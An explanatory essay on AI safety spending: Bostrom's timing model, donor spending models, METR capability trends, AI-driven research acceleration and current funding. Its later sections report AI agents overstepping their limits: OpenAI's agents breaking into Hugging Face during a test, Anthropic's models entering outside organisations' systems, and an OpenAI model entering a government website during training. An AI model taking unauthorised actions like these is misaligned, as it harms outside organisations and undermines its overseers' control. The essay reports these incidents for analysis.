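In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligent AI to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He counts only the interests of people who already exist (a person-affecting view). About 170,000 of them die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of the diseases that kill them, including ageing.

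Suppose people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it immediately would increase average life expectancy as long as:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

Here x is the chance that it kills everyone, and the condition holds whenever x is below about 97 percent. The threshold depends heavily on what success would bring, and would fall to 33 percent if people gained only 20 extra years.

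Those figures compare launching now with never launching. If safety research reduces the risk over time, it may be better to wait. Bostrom assumes in his basic timing model that the risk falls by the same proportion every year, while people continue to die at the usual rate. The best delay, in years, is then:

t = (1/r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

In this formula, p is the initial risk and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ (1/40) and m₁ (1/1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. The formula gives these delays:

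| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay if the initial risk is 20% | Best delay if the initial risk is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

People gain little by waiting for safety research if it hardly reduces the risk, and they don't need to wait long if it reduces the risk very quickly.

Bostrom doesn't expect progress to be so steady. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only its predecessors. Once they have AGI itself, he expects a "safety windfall", with very rapid progress for weeks or months, fairly fast progress for perhaps another year, and slower progress after that. He concludes that, under many assumptions, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it fully.

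His paper is about when to deploy AI, not how large safety budgets should be. He also says it does not by itself support any particular policy. Anyone who cites it against safety spending is confusing delaying AI with funding research, which need not cause any delay.

If anything, the basic model gives a reason to spend more. Suppose the initial risk is 50 percent. If it falls by 10 percent a year, the best plan is to wait more than nine years and then launch with a remaining risk of about 19 percent. If extra research made it fall by 50 percent a year, the best plan would be to wait less than four years and launch with a risk of about 3 percent. Fewer people would die during the wait, and the expected deaths from the launch would also be lower. This argument depends on whether money speeds up safety research, which Bostrom does not examine. But he lists more funding for AI safety among the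 possible good side effects of a failed campaign for a pause.

There are two objections to his advice to hurry towards AGI. First, people who care about future generations would accept a much longer delay to prevent extinction, and he leaves their view for later work. Second, the catastrophe in his models happens at launch, but a dangerous system may not be safe to study for a year even if the company doesn't release it. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face during a test. Secure facilities would have to be ready, and paid for, before the pause began.

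### How fast should a donor spend?

Several people have tried to calculate how quickly donors should spend a fixed stock of money on AI safety. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* presents a deliberately simple model in which AGI arrives on an unknown date and kills everyone unless donors have paid for enough safety research, but nobody knows how much is enough. Unspent money earns a return, and if humanity survives, donors can spend what is left on other good things.

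The best rate of spending depends on the date by which AGI has an even chance of arriving:

- If that date is ten years away, donors should spend 5 percent of their capital a year for the first decade and 1 to 2 percent a year afterwards.
- If it is 2050, spending should peak at about 3 percent a year.
- If it is a century away, they should spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1 percent a year.

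The model's author admitted that it was wrong in many details, including its assumption that donors can immediately turn any amount of money into research. The author built it to check whether shorter timelines justify faster spending after accounting for investment returns, and in this model they do.

Cook and Corlouer built a more detailed model, in which a single donor controls all the money. The donor can pay for research, pay for influence over the companies and governments that shape AI, or save. In the model, doubling yearly spending on research produces 1.23 times as much research, and doubling spending on influence produces 1.15 times as much influence. Influence also fades by half in less than three years.

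Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is, and the chance of success rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve. Extra preparation helps a great deal in the steep middle of the curve but hardly helps near either end. A donor who can soon reach the middle should spend quickly to get there, while one who cannot may do better to save until it is within reach.

Cook and Corlouer calculated the best average spending for the rest of the 2020s, as a share of the donor's capital per year:

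| If AGI arrived in 2022, the chance of success would be | Median date 2030 | Median date 2040 | Median date 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (easy) | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| 10% (medium) | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| 4% (hard) | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

The last row has ranges because Cook and Corlouer give different figures for the same case in different places. At the time, they estimated that donors concerned about AI were spending at most 3 percent a year.

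The dates in the table were 8, 18 and 28 years away when it was published. Ord's current median is 12 years away, between the first two. Choosing the right rate matters more when time is short. In the medium case, the best schedule was 39 percent better than spending 4 percent a year indefinitely if the median date was 2030, but only 12 percent better if it was 2050.

In both models, donors should spend faster when AI is near, but the best rates differ greatly. With a median date about ten years away, the best rate is 5 percent a year in the simple model and at least 25 percent in Cook and Corlouer's. A likely reason is that donors in the simple model can still do good with leftover money after AGI arrives, whereas in Cook and Corlouer's model that money is worth nothing. An earlier version of the simple model also gave leftover money no value, and its best rate was much higher. A donor who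 expects money to matter little after AGI, because AI has either made everyone rich or killed them, should spend much more now.

### Doubts about the numbers

Cook and Corlouer's model has about 40 adjustable quantities. Cook estimated their values and wrote that he had spent "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". He later drew nearly all of them at random from plausible ranges to find a spending rate that would work reasonably well in many situations. The best constant rate was 4 to 6 percent a year. If the rate could change once, the best plan was about 8 percent until 2030 and 6 percent afterwards. These figures are easier to defend than 35 percent, and still higher than what donors were spending.

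Their assumption about savings also looks worse in hindsight. They expected money for AI safety to grow by 20 percent a year at first, partly because new donors would join. In October 2022, they estimated the effective altruism movement's wealth at $32.3 billion, of which $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX collapsed the following month, which shows that donors who postpone grants risk losing the money as well as time.

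One reader raised more basic objections. No single donor controls all the money, and if others will pay for the work anyway, a particular donor may do better by saving. To calculate the best spending rate, that donor would have to predict how the others will respond. The reader also found an error in the treatment of spending just before AGI arrives and considered the exact results unreliable. Cook replied that the main results included no such spending.

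Another reader thought something in the model had to be wrong, because it would clearly be a terrible idea for donors to lower their standards far enough to spend so much. The reader suggested that donors might already be funding every project that seemed worthwhile, or that lavish spending might damage their reputation. This is a serious problem for the high figures, because the model assumes there is always something useful left to buy. Cook and Corlouer also mention that donors lacked large projects with high returns and the staff to assess proposals.

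A commenter on the simple model argued that safety research was short of people rather than money. Researchers can't save their working hours for later, but experienced ones can spend some of their time recruiting others. When the author adapted the model to labour, the best plan was to do nothing but recruit until 2050, the median date for AGI. Under that plan, there would be an even chance of AGI arriving before anyone had done any research. The author was unsure whether the adaptation was right, and the result shows how extreme the case for growth can become when a model leaves out what people learn by doing the work.

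### A share of savings or a share of income

The percentages in these models are shares of a donor's capital, while those in Jones's model are shares of GDP. Cook and Corlouer assumed that donors had set aside about $4 billion for AI safety. Spending 35 percent of that each year would come to $1.4 billion, or less than 0.005 percent of American GDP. Jones's published budget of 15.8 percent of GDP is about 3,500 times as large.

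The case for saving is also different for a government, which usually has no AI safety fund to invest and raises the money every year through taxes or borrowing. If it postpones a grant, it saves interest on its debt, usually at a rate far below the 20 percent growth that Cook and Corlouer assumed for donors. A government can still have good reason to wait until it knows what to buy. But unless it puts the money in a dedicated fund, the next government may spend it on something else.

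## Whether AI progress is fast in the ways the argument needs

People who want to invest more in AI safety and governance now and people who want to wait both rely on a guess about how fast AI is improving. By late 2026 there was strong evidence of very fast progress on tasks a computer can grade, but much weaker evidence of such progress on the messier work that would transform a laboratory or an economy.

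### How long a task can a model finish?

METR hires contractors with an average of about five years of relevant experience to do its tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It uses the average time of those who succeed as the length of the task. An AI agent then tries every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 percent time horizon as the length at which that chance is one half. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long the agent works, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

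All but the last of these figures come from Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*:

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | METR's update of November 2026 | about a work week |

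The last row is second-hand. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, attributes it to The Information, along with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The older estimate of seven months came from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, which also found signs of a faster pace since 2024. Here is what different rates would mean if they continued, counting 50 working weeks in a year:

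| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Time from one-week tasks to one-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 3.3 years |
| 4 months | 8 times | 1.9 years |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 1.7 years |

It hardly matters which of the two faster rates is right, but a return to the old rate would nearly double the time available.

The longest time horizons are unreliable because METR needs failures as well as successes to fit its curve. If a model solves nearly everything, the curve could cross 50 percent at 20 hours or at 60. Long tasks are also scarce. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January, only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those and relied on estimates for the rest. Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95 percent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran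 from 5.3 to 66 hours.

In May, METR warned that it could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. It published results from longer tasks on 20 November. That day, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those capabilities were also getting harder to measure. For about six months, the best-known public measure could not distinguish between the strongest models. The milestone-based laws that Bengio and colleagues proposed need funding for tests that remain hard enough to measure the newest models.

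### What the tests leave out

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50 percent success rate is a low bar. The bar makes a large difference. On METR's older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 percent success but only 27 minutes at 80 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

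Witkin also argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are unrealistic, because a computer can score them and hardly any penalize mistakes, and that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative group of people.

These objections cast more doubt on the length of the horizon than on its growth rate. METR finds very similar trends at 50 and 80 percent success. If its contractors took twice as long as they should have on every task, the true horizons would be half as long as reported, but the doubling time would be the same. The doubling time would change only if the error were larger for long tasks than for short ones, which is possible because many of the long times are estimates.

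The type of task is a more serious problem. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other work, including self-driving and operating a computer. METR found similar exponential trends but very different time horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

METR's November update added tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on code by rewarding whatever runs correctly, but checking whether a research direction was worth choosing takes longer.

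A second measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80 percent time horizon. At 14 points a year the horizon would double every 4.3 months, and at 16.4 points every 3.7 months, which fits METR's recent figures well. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the rule comes from models that METR had tested and both measures favour work that is easy to grade.

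So the evidence firmly supports premise 1 for well-specified work. A safety budget based on the pace of progress from 2019 to 2023 is out of date. But these charts don't show when AI will be able to run a research programme or a company without people.

### Why hackers need less reliability

Marcus's objection to the 50 percent success bar is weaker for hacking than for ordinary jobs. An accountant who gets half the accounts wrong is useless, but a criminal loses little when an agent fails repeatedly, and can try again or choose another victim.

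Retrying has limits, because an agent may fail some tasks every time. In METR's example, a GPT-5 agent attempted tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, one attempt at each task would solve about half of the full set, five attempts would solve about 66 percent, and no number of attempts would solve more than about two-thirds. If every attempt at every task had an independent 50 percent chance of success, five attempts would solve about 97 percent.

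However, an attacker who can choose targets doesn't need to solve every task, and recent models can search very widely. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of serious, previously unknown security flaws in 2026, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July showed that such abilities can also cause harm when nobody intends an attack.

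An attacker who finds a security flaw still has to exploit it to do damage, and defenders can use the same AI models to find flaws first. But the case for spending on cyber defence and on controlling AI agents doesn't depend on AI being reliable or good at tasks that need judgement.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

If AI speeds up its own development, which researchers call recursive self-improvement (RSI), today's rate of progress may be a poor guide to next year's.

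OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, updated in November, estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. The agents succeeded more often on these longer tasks in October than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could handle at this low success rate more than doubled in seven months. But OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved.

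The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. The researchers OpenAI asked said that most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra still came from people.

Naam considers such data far more informative than test scores. After allowing for vague instructions and faulty tools, he calculates that agents succeed 80 percent of the time only on real tasks of up to about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's chart are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

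A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, so agents would close it in 20 months if the real-world figure doubled every four months. Naam's stronger claim is that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than that from June to October. If it doubles once a year, closing the gap would take about five years. But four months of data from one company are weak evidence of a slower trend, especially since the success rates OpenAI published for longer tasks rose quickly between March and October.

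METR has also compared the cost of progress by agents and people. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible, in which people spend roughly $2,500 on each 1 percent improvement. METR gave each of six AI models up to $10,000, enough for people to achieve about 4 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved about 1.5 percent and GPT-5.5 about 1 percent, while two older models made no real improvement. Agents were competitive with people on small budgets but fell behind on larger ones.

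### Has Anthropic doubled its pace?

Anthropic promised much stronger security and monitoring by the time AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026 it said in a public document that AI was making research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. From its figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

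METR (2026) had already found in May that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey with badly framed questions.

METR estimated from its weeks at Anthropic that the pace there had roughly doubled. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks and compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it has crossed the threshold, reversing its August finding after about three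 months.

The factor of two is uncertain. METR relied partly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the same scores gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic may partly have been catching up with its rivals. Toby Ord also arrives at 1.4, because he treats Mythos as a one-off jump from an unusually large training run.

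In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR replies that other evidence made it take the higher figure more seriously, but that Anthropic redacted most of this evidence to avoid helping other developers. METR gave little weight to the most striking number, which came from an informal poll in which staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. That was double the figure staff had reported a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

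The difference between a 1.4-fold and a twofold speed-up matters a lot for budgets. Suppose dangerous capabilities were ten years away at the old pace, and society needs a fixed amount of safety work before then. It would have about seven years at 1.4 times the pace and five at twice the pace. In the illustrative formula for finished work, with λ at 0.5, yearly spending would have to double in the first case and quadruple in the second. So if AI keeps up the faster pace, even the sceptical reading supports a substantial increase in spending on work with a deadline.

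### Whether the loop sustains itself

AI can speed up research without setting off an intelligence explosion. Suppose each doubling of AI's ability makes research 1.5 times as fast. If the next doubling requires 1.3 times as much research as the last one, it takes 13 percent less time, and progress keeps accelerating. If it requires twice as much research, it takes 33 percent longer, and progress slows even though AI is contributing more.

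A single measurement of a twofold speed-up can't show which case applies, because that depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find. METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months. But it has little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the visit. Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of these bottlenecks.

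Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. If so, the acceleration could fade when the company can no longer increase its spending so quickly. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up research, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

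A government that waits for proof of a self-sustaining loop may get it only when there is little time left to act. AI companies hold the data that would give earlier warning, such as how much research each new improvement requires. Even people who doubt that an explosion is coming have reason to fund inspectors with access to that data, because it could prove them right.

### More code, fewer products

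If AI made organisations several times as productive, the increase should eventually appear in what they produce. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had increased coding activity far more than it had increased software releases. This is probably because somebody still has to decide what to build, test it and fix what breaks, so faster coding creates a queue at the next stage.

The figures from the AI companies follow a similar pattern. At OpenAI, the work agents did each day per researcher rose elevenfold, from half a working day to 5.7 working days. Yet its models' scores on the capabilities index rose only about a sixth faster than Epoch's estimate for the whole industry. At Anthropic, staff felt 12 times as productive, but the company was progressing about twice as fast.

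Inside those companies, however, adoption is very fast. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October at list prices, 62 percent more than in September. In answer to separate questions, researchers typically said they would give up 30 percent of their team's computing power, or 40 percent of its staff, to keep the best coding agents for three months. Few other employers could spend $2,400 per employee per day, so price alone may delay such heavy use elsewhere. A delay would give governments more time to deal with job losses, but no extra time to prepare for accidents at companies whose researchers each run several agents at once.

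### Forecasts and their record

Forecasters who worked from test scores have recently been too cautious. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest 50 percent time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. By March she considered this much too conservative. The horizon reported in November was close to 40 hours, although METR measured it with new tasks. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up AI development by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and has since said he was seriously wrong. The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 as companies ran out of room to shift computing power to reinforcement learning, but this had not happened by November.

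*AI 2027*, the best-known fast forecast, underestimated progress in one respect and overestimated it in another. In this scenario, published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, AI doubles the pace of AI research in early 2027. If METR is right about Anthropic, that happened a few months early. But by late 2026 in the same scenario, AI can already complete software tasks that take people months. Naam estimates that such tasks are more than 100 times longer than those agents reliably complete in real work.

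METR's interviews suggest that AI speeds up research at Anthropic mainly by assisting people, who can try many ideas and discard the failures. This would explain both errors, because a company can double its pace that way without any agent working alone for months. The forecasters were right that AI would soon accelerate research, but they expected it to do so in a different way.

Surprises like these have led some people to shorten their forecasts considerably. Greenblatt now thinks superintelligence may be one to two years away, and his colleague Buck Shlegeris gives it about a one-in-three chance within a year. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolated Anthropic's data on the share of research that Claude leads, which rose from almost nothing early in 2026 to about a quarter in August. He concluded that Claude would lead most of it by mid-2027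 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. His forecast extends far beyond the data, which cover only a few months at one company.

Such dates are not directly comparable with Ord's median of 2038 or Erdil's of 2045, because those forecasts are about different events. Someone could expect AI to do most of the coding at Anthropic next year and still agree with Erdil that full automation of remote work is about two decades away, because most remote work involves other people, unclear goals and results that computers cannot grade. Funders should change a budget in response to a forecast only if it is about the event the budget is meant to prepare for.

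### If language models are the wrong route

The computer scientist Yann LeCun thinks that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, however much companies improve them. The results on judgement tasks are consistent with his view, but also with models merely improving more slowly at such work. Marcus attributes the recent gains largely to the tools around the models, such as programs that run and check code. But if systems that combine language models with such tools keep improving, it hardly matters for safety that the models could not have achieved the same results alone.

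If LeCun is right, preparing for an intelligence explosion in the next few years would be much less urgent. Some technical research would also lose value, especially methods that depend on how language models work internally. Other work would still be needed:

- limits on what AI agents can do, and monitoring that detects when they break out of a test
- security against hackers who use the models that already exist
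- tests for dangerous capabilities, since a model can be good at hacking without being good at most other things
- incident reporting and liability rules, which don't depend on how a system works

LeCun argues that human-level AI needs a different method, not that it is impossible. If he is right, research on how people can oversee a system more capable than themselves would still matter, and there would be more time to do it. But nobody could use METR's trend to predict when the new method would arrive, and years of experiments on language models might not prepare anyone for how the first system built with it would behave.

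## How much is spent now and whether more would reduce risk

Bengio and colleagues argued in 2023 that people were doing too little safety and governance work (premise 3) and that more money would reduce the risk (premise 4). The field had far less money then than now.

### What donors give

Private donors pay for much of the safety work outside the AI companies. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The main funders' grants for AI safety and governance, in millions of dollars, are roughly:

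| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Six smaller funders | about 25 | about 55 |
| Total | about 550 | about 1,800 |

The figures for 2026 are especially uncertain. Longview moved about $177 million in the first half of the year, and the $350 million estimate is based on the second half matching it. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, plans to give away $1 billion across all its causes. The $250 million is a guess at how much of that will go to what it calls AI resilience, which includes biosecurity and AI's effects on young people. Some money is also counted twice, because funders give to one another.

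Even so, spending has grown quickly. Coefficient Giving spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023, and the figure rose nearly ninefold in two years. The two figures may not cover exactly the same kinds of grant, but a change of definition is unlikely to explain most of the increase. Anyone who cites 2023 budgets to show that safety is neglected is using figures from when the field had much less money.

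The money still comes from very few donors. Coefficient Giving provided nearly three-quarters of the 2025 total, and apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders have all supported this work for years. Donors can also disappear, as FTX's charitable fund did when the exchange collapsed. The fund had granted about $32 million for AI safety in roughly six months, and recipients had to return many of the later donations.

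### What governments spend

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has the largest publicly known budget of any government institute for testing advanced AI. The science department, DSIT, gave it £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, a small cut in cash terms while AI was progressing very fast. In October 2026 the government promised the institute an additional £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The announcement gave no period for the money. If it is spread evenly over the three financial years from 2027/28, the yearly budget will rise from £60 million to £100 million.

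The same package included £165 million for protection against biological threats and £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in the country's critical infrastructure. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists another £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents. Some of this is clearly AI safety, and some is ordinary cyber defence or public health that uses AI, so any total for British AI safety spending depends on which items are counted.

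The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has a far smaller budget. Congress gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) $55 million for AI work in fiscal 2026, of which $10 million was for CAISI, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). CAISI received the same amount in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The administration has asked for $28 million for CAISI in 2027, even though it wants to cut NIST's budget as a whole. Congress has not yet approved the increase from CAISI's present budget, which *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts at $11 million rather than $10 million.

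There is less public information about what other governments spend. The European Union's AI Office had about 50 people working on AI governance in 2025, but its spending can't be determined from headcount alone. Chinese research institutes also do safety work, but nobody has published a reliable total for what China's government spends on it.

### Inside the companies

The largest gap in the data is for AI companies, which rarely disclose what they spend on safety. One estimate put four companies' combined safety spending in 2023 at $32 million, by multiplying guesses about the size of their safety teams by guesses about pay. That estimate is too out of date to use now. It assumed that each safety researcher at Anthropic cost about $600,000 a year. At that rate, the more than 100 people Anthropic was moving to safety and related work in November 2026 would cost over $60 million a year, or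 six times CAISI's budget.

Spending on AI safety is also hard to define. Training a model to refuse requests from criminals is safety work, but training it to stop inventing facts also helps customers, so that work could be counted as either safety or product development. In 2023, estimates of universities' annual contribution to AI safety ranged from $220,000 to $64 million, depending on how closely the research had to concern advanced AI.

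Staff are somewhat easier to count than money. In September 2025, organisations working on AI safety had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy. In 2022 the total was about 400.

Researchers who saw these figures objected that they were too low. Many people do safety work at universities and companies that do not describe themselves as safety organisations, and the list omitted several Chinese institutes. A member of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI estimated that it had 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed. The list also had some overcounts. It counted 25 people at a Cambridge centre, though one of the centre's staff thought only about a quarter of its work was relevant. The undercount is probably larger than the overcount, but if the method missed a similar share of people in both years, the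 field still almost tripled in three years.

### Money for and against regulation

Supporters and opponents of stricter AI laws spent similar sums on the American elections of November 2026. Public First, whose backers include Anthropic and Amodei, spent more than $63 million on candidates who favour stricter rules. Leading the Future, whose backers include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, spent at least $54 million on candidates it expected to favour light regulation. These figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Public First spent more than six times what Congress gives CAISI in a year.

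Ten of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won, compared with at least 41 of the 48 whom Leading the Future supported. Leading the Future's record looks better partly because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Some of its winners may also disappoint its funders. After it spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, he came out in favour of state AI regulations that they oppose.

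The clearest failure for supporters of regulation was in New York. Public First spent $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who designed the state's AI law, in a Democratic primary in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, and he lost. The race also hurt Leading the Future, because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation to the group after the company's employees protested.

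Companies also lobby Congress and the White House directly. In the third quarter of 2026, Nvidia declared $2.15 million of federal lobbying, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, though Nvidia uses a different accounting method from the other two (Infobae, *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington*, 2026). *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) put Meta's total at $5.9 million. These sums are hard to separate into spending for and against regulation because they cover other issues too. Anthropic's lobbying, for example, covered subjects including child safety, export controls and electricity bills.

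Both sides of the debate over AI regulation spent money on the elections, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told reporters that all the money was on the side of no regulation. Equal spending does not give the two sides equal chances, because a federal law has to pass the House, get 60 votes in the Senate and be signed by the president, while opponents need to stop it at only one of those stages. Supporters may therefore need to spend much more than opponents to have the same chance of success.

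### Why a small share proves little

Campaigners often compare safety spending with the money that goes into making AI more capable. Lashkari estimates that investment in AI was about 1 percent of American GDP in 2025, which comes to roughly $300 billion. The main safety donors gave $550 million that year, less than 0.2 percent of that amount.

This ratio does not show that safety needs more money. What matters is the marginal return, meaning how much risk the next unit of spending would remove. Suppose companies spend $10 billion a year developing each of two dangerous technologies, and society spends $100 million a year on the safety of each:

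| | Technology A | Technology B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe with no safety spending | 5% | 5% |
| Risk with $100 million | 1% | 4.5% |
| Risk with $200 million | 0.9% | 4% |
| Risk removed by the second $100 million | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |

The ratio is 100 to 1 in both cases. For technology A, the first $100 million paid for an obvious precaution that removed most of the danger, and little remains that money can fix. For technology B, each project removes a modest amount of risk, and many projects are still unfunded. The next $100 million would do five times as much good if spent on B rather than A, although past spending on A has been eight times as effective as past spending on B.

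Extra spending on A might still be worthwhile. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, reducing its risk by 0.1 percentage points would save 330,000 American lives on average. A funder can use the comparison to choose where to spend the next $100 million, but whether to spend it at all depends on the value of what is at stake.

The ratio also changes for reasons unrelated to safety. Most of the $300 billion goes to chips, buildings and electricity. If rising prices for these doubled the total, the safety share would halve without the problem becoming any harder.

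A small ratio can still be a warning. If very few people have worked on a problem, there are probably easy improvements left to find. Some safety work also has to grow with the industry. A testing institute that examines ten models a year can give each one only half as much attention if companies release twenty. The ratio matters much less for discoveries that every developer can use once they are made.

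Nobody has measured the marginal return on AI safety spending. Jones had to guess how effectively money reduces the risk, and members of Congress face similar uncertainty when they set CAISI's budget. A House bill would give the centre $20 million a year. FedScoop reported that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, told a hearing the right figure was closer to $100 million. He had already proposed that amount in committee but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need.

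### Do safeguards keep up without more money?

The incidents of 2026 are the most direct evidence for premise 3. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, which OpenAI called the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. In late July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during its own tests. News emerged in September that an OpenAI model had got into an Australian government health statistics website during training, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

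Besides delaying some of their training, both companies and four others agreed at the White House on 29 September to set up internal controls, board supervision and outside audits. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", which means that no court can enforce it. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, has demanded information from the first two companies about safety incidents.

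These incidents show that safeguards fell behind at two of the companies with the most money to spend on them. That supports premise 3, at least for the control of AI agents, but complicates premise 4. Kapoor and Narayanan think known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. If they are right, OpenAI already had the knowledge and money it needed to prevent the attack, so a research grant to a university would not have helped. An inspector with the right to examine the test beforehand might have prevented it.

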